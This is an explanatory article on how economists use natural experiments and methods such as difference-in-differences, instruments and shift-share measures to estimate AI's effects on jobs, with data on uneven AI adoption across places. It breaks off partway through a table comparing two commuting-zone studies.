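# Natural experiments on AI and jobs: evidence from uneven adoption and access

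## Natural experiments and the question of AI and jobs

A natural experiment is a situation in which events outside a researcher's control give some people a treatment and leave similar people without it. Economists use natural experiments to study how artificial intelligence affects jobs because they cannot randomly assign AI to whole economies. AI has reached regions, countries, firms and workers at different times and to different degrees. Economists compare people who gained or lost it with similar people who did not, and try to estimate its effect on employment, pay and output.

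The simpler approach is to compare the labor market before and after some date, usually November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request. But much else changed around that time. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, as Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) recounts. Firms that had hired heavily in the pandemic boom were shrinking their workforces. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's institute for economic policy research, also points to remote work, which can slow learning on the job and so make a young recruit worth less to an employer. Tariffs followed, and the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, warned that firms' reluctance to hire could persist if uncertainty stayed high,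 according to American Banker's *Fed's Jefferson 'cautious' about labor market gains*. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) tries to explain the weak market for young workers with five factors, only one of which concerns AI: AI-related job openings, total job openings, manufacturing employment, the foreign-born population and women's employment in the federal government.

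A before-and-after comparison adds all of this together. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that compared US white-collar employment with the path it would have followed had its growth from 2005 to 2019 continued. Any shortfall is the combined result of everything that changed after 2019, and the report's researchers name interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes alongside AI.

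Asking employers does not solve the problem. Some firms attribute layoffs to AI, but Fortune (2026) reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspects some of them are presenting bad news, such as past over-hiring, as good news. In the same article, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab says that a company that blames AI can avoid telling investors it has coped badly with tariffs or a shrinking supply of immigrant workers.

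### The counterfactual and difference-in-differences

Economists want to know what would have happened to the same people over the same period without AI, but nobody can observe this counterfactual. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede this about their own well-known work on young workers, noting that no experiment compares "a world with AI to one without". Researchers therefore have to estimate the counterfactual, and how far anyone should believe the result depends largely on the method they choose.

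A comparison group usually gives a better estimate than a trend line of what would have happened without the treatment. The treatment is whatever the researcher wants to know the effect of, such as the arrival of an AI tool. The comparison group does not get the treatment but lives through the same interest rates, tariffs and pandemic as the group that does. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compare recent graduates with older, more experienced graduates and with young people who are similarly inexperienced but have no degree. A slump that hit all graduates would also show up in the first group, and one that hit all young people would also show up in the second.

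The standard way to use a comparison group is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular research design of its kind. It takes the change in the treated group and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same period:

$$\text{estimate} = (Y_{\text{treated, after}} - Y_{\text{treated, before}}) - (Y_{\text{comparison, after}} - Y_{\text{comparison, before}})$$

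Here Y is the average outcome, for example the share of adults who have a job. In an invented example with two regions, employment falls from 70% to 69% in the high-AI region and rises from 68% to 69% in the low-AI region. The estimate is (69 − 70) − (69 − 68) = −2 percentage points.

The low-AI region serves as the counterfactual. If the high-AI region had also gained a point, it would have reached 71%, but it ended at 69%, 2 points lower. Cruder comparisons give different estimates. The high-AI region fell by 1 point over the period, and the difference between the two regions afterwards was zero, since both ended at 69%.

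The regions don't have to start out alike. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that a lasting difference in level drops out in the subtraction, so it doesn't matter if one region has always had more jobs because it has more universities. The comparison is biased if something other than AI would have changed the two regions differently over the period.

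### Parallel trends

Difference-in-differences therefore assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount. When this assumption fails, the estimate equals the true effect plus whatever gap would have opened between the groups anyway. Suppose the high-AI region has many banks and software firms, and higher interest rates alone would have set it back by 1.5 points relative to the other region. Then AI accounts for only 0.5 points of the 2-point loss.

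A similar dispute is under way about American data. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that about 38% of workers in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They regard these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Rogelberg (2026), in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, extends the argument to trade-war uncertainty and slowing immigration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree about interest rates. They say it is far from obvious that AI exposure and sensitivity to rates go together, because construction is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI.

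The mistake is easy to make in a regression. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes the model a researcher would estimate if they suspected ChatGPT but not monetary policy. The model allows the trend in exposed occupations to change after the launch, but not their response to interest rates to differ from that of other occupations. The ChatGPT term then includes any additional effect the rate rises had on exposed occupations.

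Nobody can test parallel trends directly, because it is a claim about what the treated group would have done without the treatment. But if the two groups moved together for years before the treatment, it is easier to believe that they would have continued to do so without it. Researchers therefore usually compute the gap between the groups in each earlier period to see whether it was already widening or closing. The World Bank's *An Adversarial or “Long and Squiggly” Test*, a blog post on the method, recommends plotting both series as well as the difference between them, and treats earlier trends as more convincing when they are long and squiggly. This makes sense because two lines that rise and dip together through several shocks probably respond to the same forces, while two nearly straight lines can run side by side by accident.

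Passing the check is still not proof, because parallel trends in earlier periods do not show whether they hold in the period that matters, according to the documentation of did, a software package for producing these estimates. This is a serious worry in the AI case. Two groups of occupations can move together through years of low interest rates and diverge when rates jump by 5 percentage points, as they did only months before ChatGPT's release. The pandemic adds to the problem, because a researcher who uses 2021 as the baseline is measuring from the peak of a boom.

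The check is also often weak. Roth and colleagues warn that it may miss a real divergence because the data are too noisy. If a survey cannot reliably detect a drift of half a point a year, it could miss one that adds up to 2 points over four years, as much as the entire estimate in the example above. They also describe a selection problem. If researchers go ahead only with comparisons that pass the check, their results will be distorted because some of those comparisons will have passed by luck.

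The usefulness of comparing pre-trends also depends on how the treated group came to be treated, which *When should pre-trends be parallel?* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2026) examines. A firm that buys AI because its managers expect many more orders next year may follow the same trend as other firms until it adopts, so the comparison would not reveal the expected increase.

Some econometricians have concluded that researchers should stop checking whether earlier trends were parallel. *In Defense of the Pre-Test* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) argues that this goes too far. It proposes that researchers decide beforehand how large an earlier divergence they will tolerate. If the data exceed that limit, they stop. If not, they assume that the later divergence is no worse than the earlier one and widen the margin of error to allow for it. The paper applies this method to three outcomes of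 a local government reform in Vietnam. For one of them, whether a district had an agricultural center, the earlier trends diverge so much that the paper gives no estimate. This seems the right way to read the AI studies, since few of them compare groups with perfectly parallel histories.

Two smaller conditions are that the treatment has no effect before it starts and that trends are parallel in the units the study uses. A firm that stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year breaks the first condition, and its hiring freeze will look like a trend that was already under way. The second condition matters because the choice of units can change the answer. Suppose the treated occupation has 1,000 jobs, and the comparison occupation has 100 and adds 10. Without the treatment, the treated occupation would have added 10 jobs if trends are parallel in numbers of jobs, or 100 if they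 are parallel in percentages.

### Access, adoption and exposure

"High-AI" and "low-AI" can refer to access, adoption or exposure, so studies that seem to disagree are sometimes comparing different things. Access is whether a person, firm or place can use an AI tool. Adoption is whether, and how much, they use it. Exposure is a score for how far AI could do, or is used for, the tasks of an occupation, industry or region.

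A comparison by access estimates the average effect of making a tool available to everyone who could use it, including those who never do. This is the relevant estimate for a ban or a company rollout. Its advantage is that access often varies for reasons unrelated to the individual worker. For example, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot supported only some programming languages when it launched in 2021, an accident of timing that aleximas lists among the uses of natural experiments in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* The drawback is that workers without official access may still use AI. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech by a Fed governor, Barr (2026) cites evidence that some workers use AI tools without their managers' knowledge.

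Comparing adopters with non-adopters comes closer to measuring the effect of using AI, but firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do may have been expanding anyway. Adoption is also hard to measure. Surveys that count firms report lower adoption than surveys that count workers, because large firms adopt more. Barr notes that even where AI is clearly in use, the depth of use remains unclear.

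Exposure is the easiest measure to obtain, since a researcher needs only a list of occupations and their tasks, but it is also the furthest from actual use. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most scores for measuring whether AI could feasibly do a task while leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether AI is used. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that the scores also exist only for today's occupations, so they omit jobs that AI creates. A comparison by exposure estimates how far more exposed occupations have diverged from less exposed ones, but attributing that divergence to AI requires an argument that nothing else explains it. Comparison groups also rarely have no AI at all. The low-AI region in the example presumably uses some, in which case the 2 points measure the effect of its neighbor's extra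 AI.

Which of these a researcher has in mind even changes the date of the treatment. Anyone in the United States could use ChatGPT from November 2022. But Iscenko and Curto Millet observe that the interface firms needed to build ChatGPT's technology into their own systems came out on March 1, 2023, and the version with data protection for businesses on August 28, 2023. A fall in hiring in January 2023 might fit the first date. It is hard to square with the idea that companies had by then reorganized their work around AI. (When different groups get a tool at different dates, a staggered rollout, the arithmetic of difference-in-differences has further traps.)

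### Instruments and spillovers

Because adopters choose themselves, researchers can use an instrument, which is a source of variation in adoption that affects the outcome only through adoption. For example, a firm might hand out AI licenses by lottery. If 60% of winners use the tool, 20% of losers find it on their own, and winners' output is 4% higher on average, then winning raised AI use by 40 percentage points. The average gain for workers who used AI because they won is therefore 4% ÷ 0.4 = 10%. This figure applies only to those workers, not to enthusiasts who would have used AI regardless or refusers who never would.

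For this to work, the instrument has to shift adoption and have no other connection to the outcome. Researchers can confirm only the first requirement from the data. If the winners also got a training course, the 10% combines the effects of AI and training. Outside of lotteries, most instruments fail the second requirement. For example, fast broadband might well encourage firms to use AI, but it also makes remote work easier, which has its own effects on who gets hired.

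A spillover is an effect of the treatment on people in the comparison group. Roth and colleagues note that the standard method assumes there are none. In the two-region example, suppose that without AI employment would have risen by 2 points in both regions, to 72% in the high-AI region and 70% in the low-AI region. Firms in the high-AI region use AI to undercut their rivals across the border, and employment ends up at 69% in each region. The true effect is −3 points in the high-AI region and −1 in the low-AI region, but the method still returns −2, because it uses the low-AI region to estimate what would have happened without AI, even though AI reduced employment there too. If work instead moved from the high-AI region to the low-AI one, the method would exaggerate the loss. For this reason, difference-in-differences gives a relative effect, the difference between more and less treated groups,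 which can differ greatly from the aggregate effect on the whole economy.

### Speed, output, jobs and pay

Some studies of AI and work measure how long a single task takes. Others count output, such as customer problems solved or code completed, and others look at labor market outcomes such as hiring, employment, hours or pay. A finding about one of these outcomes often doesn't establish what happened to the others.

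A large gain in task speed can produce a much smaller gain in output. As aleximas points out, a programmer who writes code twice as fast still waits for colleagues to review it and sits in meetings. If writing code takes 40% of the week and AI halves that time, the programmer saves a fifth of the week. Spreading the saved time across all of the work would raise output by at most 25%, and output may not rise at all if reviewers cannot keep up.

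If programmers do become 25% more productive, the effect on employment depends on how much more software customers buy. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, higher productivity lowers prices, and employment can grow if people respond by buying much more. If customers buy 10% more software, the industry needs 12% fewer programmers (1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88), but if they buy 50% more, it needs 20% more programmers. Because the same productivity gain can lead to either result, even a flawless study of output cannot determine what happens to jobs.

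Hiring and employment figures can give very different impressions of the same event, because employment also depends on who leaves. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which nobody is hired or fired for one year. Hiring falls by 100%. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%, because nobody replaces those who turn 26, while every other age group is unchanged. If the 65-year-olds retire, total employment falls by only about 2%.

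Hours can fall while headcount stays the same. Pay is the hardest measure to interpret because it can move in the opposite direction to employment. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue, in a theory that Iscenko and Curto Millet summarize, that the direction of pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, and the occupation may end up with fewer people on higher wages. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job, and wages may fall as employment rises. Average pay also rises when a firm stops recruiting juniors, even if nobody gets a raise.

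### The main designs

Each of the designs that economists have used to study AI finds its variation somewhere else, and each has its own characteristic weakness.

| Design | Source of variation | Typical outcome | Main threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regional comparisons | Some regions use AI more, or have more of the industries and occupations exposed to it | Employment, unemployment, wages | Other shocks that hit high-AI regions harder; spillovers between regions |
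| Country and language gaps | Tools are unavailable in some countries, or work worse in some human or programming languages | Output of programmers and other online workers | Users who get around the limits; countries and languages that differ in other ways |
| Bans and outages | A government or a technical failure suddenly cuts access | Output and task speed over days or weeks | Switching to other tools; too short for employment to adjust |
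| Workplace rollouts | Teams in a firm get a tool at different dates | Problems solved or code completed per worker | Managers who choose which teams go first; one firm may not resemble others |
| Freelance markets | AI can do some kinds of freelance work and not others | Job postings, contracts, earnings | Clients and freelancers who move between kinds of work |
| Payroll and register data | Occupations differ in exposure; workers and firms differ in adoption | Employment, hiring, hours, pay | Interest rates and other forces that track exposure; adopters who differ from the rest |

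## Where AI is used and why

To compare regions with high and low AI use, economists first have to identify them. Most available figures come from AI companies and estimates of website traffic. The figures all show that some places use AI far more than others, but they differ on how much more, and sometimes on which places lead.

### Conversations, computers and website visits

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an index of how heavily each place uses its product. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) defines the index as

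$$\text{usage index} = \frac{\text{place's share of Claude use}}{\text{place's share of the working-age population}}$$

A country with 2% of the people and 4% of the use scores 2. According to Dataconomy, Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.20 in August 2025; Washington, D.C. (3.82) and Utah (3.78) had the highest scores in the United States. Tarre (2026) reports in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that Australia had moved into first place worldwide by July 2026, with a score above 6.

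The index measures the volume of use, so one heavy user can outweigh dozens of occasional ones. It also covers only Claude, so it misses an accountant who uses ChatGPT all day. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic (2026) published in June, about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The survey left out infrequent users, so Claude's whole user base may be less lopsided. Still, the index partly reflects where programmers are.

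Microsoft instead estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period, which it calls AI User Share. The estimate relies on telemetry, the usage data that computers send back to Microsoft, and covers rival services such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude as well as Microsoft's own Copilot. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 18.8% worldwide, 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

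Misra, Wang and colleagues extended Microsoft's measure to US counties in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (May 2026). They estimate that 32.9% of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Maryland has the highest rate of any state, 36.3%, just ahead of Utah and Texas (Route Fifty, *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US*, 2026). Williamsburg, Virginia, home to the College of William & Mary (Fortune, 2026), has the highest county rate, 73.7%.

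Most of Microsoft's data come from desktops and laptops, so its researchers infer phone use from figures on who owns which devices. Microsoft's measure also counts someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe as much as someone who writes code with it all week. This may partly explain why the rankings differ. California came third on Anthropic's index in August 2025, with 2.13 times the use its population would predict, according to Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025), but it is not in Microsoft's top five. Some of the difference could be due to changes in the months between the two measurements, but Claude's popularity with programmers probably matters too.

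World Bank researchers use a third method, counting visits to AI websites as estimated by the web-analytics firm Semrush. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) tracked the 60 most-visited tools up to mid-2025. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, ChatGPT had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income countries in May 2025, 8 times as many as in lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as many as in upper-middle-income countries.

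Counts of website visits leave out phone apps and AI built into other software. They also depend on which websites are included. Liu and colleagues found that several Chinese tools get more than 90% of their traffic from within China, so counting only ChatGPT visits would badly understate Chinese use. A newer series from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs to March 2026 but has the same problem because it covers only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

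A 50-fold gap is much larger than the one in Microsoft's figures, in which the share of people using AI in the Global North is less than twice the share in the Global South. This is partly because the Global South includes many middle-income countries along with the poorest. The other reason is that people in rich countries who use AI probably also use it more often, which Microsoft's measure doesn't count. For a study of jobs, frequency of use is arguably the more important of the two, because a worker who tries a chatbot once a month is unlikely to change how many people an employer needs.

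### Whether the gaps are narrowing

The gap in Claude use between U.S. states has narrowed. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that the top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. This measure counts each state equally, whatever its population. If people in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. used Claude equally, any five would account for about 10%, so the top five were still well ahead.

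Convergence has also slowed. In January Anthropic estimated that states would reach roughly equal use in 2 to 5 years, and in March it changed this to 5 to 9. The January estimate came from a simple model in which each state's index moves toward 1 by a constant proportion every quarter:

$$\ln(\text{index}_{t}) = \alpha + \beta \,\ln(\text{index}_{t-1}) + \varepsilon$$

The smaller β is, the faster the states converge. A plain regression gave β ≈ 0.77, which implies that 90% of the gap would close in a little over two years. But the index comes from a sample of conversations, so a state that scored too high by luck in August will tend to score lower in November, which looks like convergence even if nobody there changes their habits. Anthropic therefore used each state's mix of occupations as an instrument, because it predicts Claude use but is unrelated to sampling luck. This raised β to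 between 0.86 and 0.89, which implies that closing 90% of the gap would take four to five years.

Even if Claude use is really converging across states, overall AI use might not be. An office worker in Ohio who switches from ChatGPT to Claude narrows the gap in Claude use between states without using any more AI.

Between countries, Claude use has become slightly more unequal. The top 20 countries' share of per-person use rose from 45% to 48%, Anthropic found. Microsoft also describes a widening divide, in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), its report on late 2025, and in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). With the second-quarter figures that 凤凰网 gives, the series looks like this:

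| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference (points) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the richer and poorer regions is growing in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. Both regions are adding users at about the same proportional rate, and the richer one started from a higher base.

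These movements complicate studies of the years just after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's first state figures describe August 2025, and Microsoft's first county estimates came out in May 2026. A researcher who uses them to sort places into high-AI and low-AI groups for 2023 has to assume that the ranking was the same then. That is a strong assumption for a period when states were converging and Australia climbed to the top of a global table.

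### What predicts adoption

Across countries, the best-documented predictor of AI use is income. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person has about 0.7% higher Claude use per person, so a country twice as rich would use Claude about 60% more per person. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity and skills among the constraints that often limit AI use in poorer countries. An earlier paper, Liu and Wang's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, reports that English fluency is also associated with higher use. Language matters partly because the tools work better in some languages than in others.

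Income predicts Claude use less clearly within the United States, where people's occupations matter more. Anthropic calculates that the share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical occupations alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states. Misra and colleagues find a similar pattern in Microsoft's county data, with higher AI use where more people work in professional and technical services, information, finance and health care, and lower use where more work in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. This holds among counties with similar incomes, age profiles and degrees of urbanization.

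The link between education and AI use is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that places with higher Claude use also have more educated users, but it bases this on Claude's estimates of how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand users' prompts. Those estimates might reflect the kind of task as much as the person. The college towns at the top of Microsoft's county ranking also suggest a link with education, although they have many young people too.

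All of these are correlations, but Schubert (2026) offers something closer to a causal estimate for remote work. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert tests whether firms that hired more remote workers during the pandemic adopted generative AI faster afterwards. Firms that embrace remote work may simply be more modern, so Schubert uses competitors' likely remote work offers as an instrument. Firms that recruit in labor markets where other employers are likely to offer remote work as a perk have to match the offer or lose candidates. Schubert compares firms under more and less of this pressure, controlling for how well their work suits remote working and AI, and for the technology they had before the pandemic.

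A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of job ads offering remote or hybrid work in 2021–2022 raised the share of ads mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 percentage points. Across occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. Schubert argues that remote work led firms to invest in digital systems and hire technical staff and managers, which made AI easier to introduce later. The effect was larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert reads these orders as a sign that remote work had gone badly, which would have given those firms more reason to automate.

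A firm surrounded by employers who offer remote work may also be surrounded by employers who are good at AI, and may learn from them or poach their staff. The instrument would then affect AI adoption by a second route. An alternative instrument, based on pre-pandemic commute times, gives similar results and is less open to this objection, though long commutes are also common in big cities. The within-firm result helps too, because how modern a firm is overall can't explain why AI spread further in some of its occupations than in others. Job ads capture only official adoption, so the study doesn't show whether remote workers are also quicker to use AI on their own initiative.

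### The same traits drive employment

A plain comparison of high-use and low-use places relies on parallel trends, but the traits that predict adoption also affect how fast employment grows.

Remote work makes firms adopt AI, and it may also make them less willing to hire juniors. A region with many remote-friendly firms could therefore have high AI use and weak youth hiring even if AI had no effect on hiring. Researchers can't reuse Schubert's instrument to estimate AI's effect on jobs, because the instrument shifts remote work as well as AI adoption.

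Differences in industry mix cause a similar problem. The industries associated with high AI use include information and finance, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to interest rates. Washington has the highest AI use among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, which Misra and colleagues attribute to its federal, legal and consulting work. A cut in federal payrolls would reduce employment there regardless of how residents used chatbots. In both cases, a comparison that ignored industry mix would make AI look more harmful than it is.

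Other traits bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta also rank high in AI use, while many of the metropolitan areas near the bottom are older industrial regions that grow slowly. Fast-growing southern cities were attracting people and employers long before ChatGPT, so a plain comparison would attribute to AI jobs that it didn't create. Growth could even cause AI use, if a booming city attracts young graduates who already use AI. Because the biases run in both directions, a researcher can't treat the naive estimate as an upper or lower limit on the true effect.

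### How smoothing adds to the problem

Researchers usually control for traits such as age and industry, so that they compare places that are alike in these respects but differ in AI use. This is harder with Microsoft's county estimates, because the estimates are themselves calculated partly from some of those traits.

Many counties have too few Microsoft users for a reliable figure. Misra and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model in which the AI use of county *i*, written μᵢ, depends on several components:

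$$\text{logit}(\mu_i) = \alpha + x_i'\beta + s_{\text{state}(i)} + u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The logit transformation keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. α is a national baseline, xᵢ contains the county's age structure and how urban it is, s is an effect shared by the whole state, u pulls each county's estimate toward those of its neighbors, and ε is noise. The more telemetry a county has, the closer its estimate stays to the data and the less it depends on the other components. Harding County, New Mexico, has only 635 people, so its estimate comes almost entirely from its neighbors, its age structure and its rural location. For 268 of 3,143 counties, the researchers discard the model's figure as unreliable and substitute a simpler one based on age and state.

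If two small counties had almost no telemetry, the model might estimate their AI use from age alone, assigning 30% to a county full of people in their early twenties and 15% to one full of people nearing retirement. Over the next few years, the share of residents with jobs would rise in the younger county as students graduated and found work, and fall in the older one as people retired. A researcher who plotted employment against estimated AI use would find that the county with more AI gained jobs, but age would have produced both the estimates and the changes in employment.

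This also makes some of the descriptive findings partly circular. Misra and colleagues report that AI use rises steeply with the share of residents aged 18 to 24, but that share is one of the inputs to their estimate of AI use. The pattern is probably real, since they cite Pew and Gallup surveys in which young adults use AI more, but the county data are weaker independent evidence for it than they appear.

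Controlling for age and urbanization leaves very little variation among small counties, because almost nothing else distinguishes their estimates. Large counties retain more, since their estimates rest mostly on their own telemetry, but the remaining variation is still limited. In one check, the researchers removed each state in turn and predicted its counties' figures from age and urbanization, using relationships learned in the rest of the country. Across 1,602 large counties, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates, or about three-quarters of the variation. This somewhat overstates the role of demographics, because both sets of figures went through the same later adjustments for broadband and device ownership. Those adjustments create another problem, since broadband also makes remote work easier.

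Smoothing also weakens comparisons between adjacent counties, which economists often make assuming that neighbors share a labor market and most local shocks. It pulls each county's estimate toward those of its neighbors, which shrinks the differences in AI use that the comparison relies on and spreads any error in one county's figure to the counties around it. These problems don't make the estimates bad for their intended purpose. Misra and colleagues present them as a way to measure where people use AI, and warn against reading the patterns as causal.

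## Comparing employment across regions

Because a booming region may adopt more AI, economists rarely compare regions by their actual AI use alone. They usually predict each region's use from its industries, by multiplying the national growth of AI use in each industry by that industry's share of local employment and adding up the results:

$$\text{exposure}_r = \sum_i \text{share}_{ri} \times \text{growth}_i$$

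Here shareᵣᵢ is the share of region r's workers in industry i, and growthᵢ is the nationwide growth of AI use in that industry. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it combines national shifts with local shares. Suppose AI use grows by 30 percentage points in finance and 5 points in farming. A region with 20% of its workers in finance and 80% in farming scores 0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 5 = 10. A region with 5% in finance and 95% in farming scores 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 5 = 6.25.

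The formula doesn't include what local firms bought. If a bank in the second region has a good year and spends the money on AI, the region still scores 6.25, unless the bank is big enough to change the national figures. Researchers can relate employment growth to the score directly, or use the score as an instrument for the AI adoption they measure in each region.

### Random shares or random shifts

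A shift-share estimate has a causal reading if either the shares or the shifts are as good as random.

If regions' industry shares are as good as random, the reasons one region specialized in finance and another in farming are unrelated to how employment in each would have changed without AI. This is the parallel trends assumption, applied to regions with different industries.

If the shifts are as good as random, the regions don't have to be similar. But the industries where AI use grew fast must not also be the ones hit by other shocks. This requires many industries, none of them dominant, so that the other shocks average out. With only finance and farming, anything that hurts finance more than farming will look like an effect of AI.

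Neither assumption is convincing for generative AI. Suppose AI has no effect on jobs, but higher interest rates cut finance employment by 10% and don't affect farming. The region with 20% of its workers in finance loses 2% of its jobs, and the region with 5% loses 0.5%. Dividing the gap of 1.5 points by the 3.75-point difference in exposure gives an apparent loss of 0.4% of jobs per point of AI exposure, even though interest rates caused all of it. If Iscenko and Curto Millet are right that AI-exposed work clusters in rate-sensitive sectors, something like this happened after 2022. The shifts were not random, because the same industries were exposed to both AI and higher rates, and neither were the shares, because regions with many banks and software firms would have done worse even without AI.

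Many researchers use industry shares from decades earlier, which can't reflect firms moving into an industry because they expected AI. But old shares do little to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates. They predict AI adoption only because regions tend to keep their specialties, so a region that specialized in finance in 1980 probably still does and is still sensitive to rates.

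A more direct remedy is to control for a second shift-share measure, built from each industry's total employment growth. This control absorbs anything that made some industries grow faster than others nationally. But if AI destroyed jobs in the industries that adopted it, the control also absorbs some of that loss.

### Commuting zones before ChatGPT

Two studies have applied this method to AI across the whole US economy. Their data end before ChatGPT's release, so they cover older kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems and speech recognition software. Both compare the same 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties with strong commuting ties that approximate local labor markets.

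In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) studied the decades 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. They had no records of which zones adopted AI, so they counted the people who would be needed to run it. They used the software that employers ask for in job ads to pick 19 "AI-related" occupations, including data scientists and software developers. They measured a zone's AI adoption over a decade as the number of these jobs it added, divided by its total employment in 2000. Their instrument combined the national growth of such jobs in each of 188 industries with the zone's industry mix in 1980.

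One study finds that zones with more AI adoption had weaker employment growth. The average zone added about four AI-related jobs per thousand workers in a decade. The study estimates that the average zone's employment rate would have grown by 0.6 percentage points more without these jobs.

This result depends heavily on the instrument. Each extra AI-related job per hundred workers goes with a fall in the employment rate of 0.24 points without the instrument and 1.59 points with it. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute the difference to local booms, which lead firms to hire programmers and other workers at the same time and so hide the damage from AI. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if a zone's 1980 industry mix affected later employment by some route other than AI. The result also depends heavily on controls for factors such as education, manufacturing and Chinese import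 competition. Without them, the instrumented estimate is only 0.67 points, which would reduce the loss in the average zone from 0.6 points to about 0.3.

The study's result is more robust than most. In a placebo test, AI adoption after 2000 did not predict employment changes between 1980 and 2000, as it might have if the high-AI zones had been in long-term decline. The estimate also holds up when the researchers drop the industries with the fastest AI growth, let each state follow its own path in each decade, or control for total employment growth by industry. They calculate that their result would become indistinguishable from zero only if the 1980 industry mix had a direct effect on employment at least 60% as large as the effect of AI.

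The study's 19 occupations may capture the effect of computing work in general rather than that of AI. They include web developers, network administrators and help-desk staff. Huang (2025) points out in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that the list is essentially every computer and mathematical occupation except actuaries. Bonfiglioli and colleagues reply that they get the same pattern when they count only data scientists, and that controlling for investment in software and computers changes the results little.

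Huang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), measures adoption more directly for 2010–2021. A US government survey asked firms in 2021 whether they used machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles. For each industry, Huang averages the shares of firms using each technology and assumes that no firm used any of them in 2010. Huang then weights these averages by a zone's 2010 industry mix to calculate the zone's exposure.

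Huang's instrument replaces both parts of this measure, using the industry mix from 1990, before the spread of the internet and modern business software, and AI adoption by firms in the European Union. If American retailers bought AI because American shoppers were spending freely, that should not affect European adoption, but a real improvement in the technology should raise adoption in both places. This approach would help less with generative AI, because the European Central Bank also raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023.

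A zone with exposure one standard deviation higher ended up with an employment rate 0.976 percentage points lower and wages 2.34% lower, relative to other zones. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.8 points for the employment loss, and the wage estimate is even less certain. Using the 1995 industry mix instead of the 1990 mix shrinks the employment estimate by about a quarter. In a placebo test, Huang finds no significant link between AI exposure after 2010 and employment changes from 1980 to 2010. But the test is too noisy to rule out an earlier decline nearly as large as the main estimate, though spread over 30 years instead of 11.

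The effect is also suspiciously large. One standard deviation of exposure amounts to about 1.3 more AI-using firms per thousand, and it is odd that such a small difference would reduce employment by ten jobs per thousand working-age people. Firms that use AI tend to be large, and averaging over five technologies understates how many firms use at least one. These facts may explain part of the effect, but exposure probably also reflects other differences between regions.

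The two studies also disagree about who lost out:

| | Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Huang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 2000–2020 | 2010–2021 |
| Measure of AI | Growth in 19 computing occupations | Share of firms using five technologies |
| Industry mix in the instrument | 1980 | 1990 |
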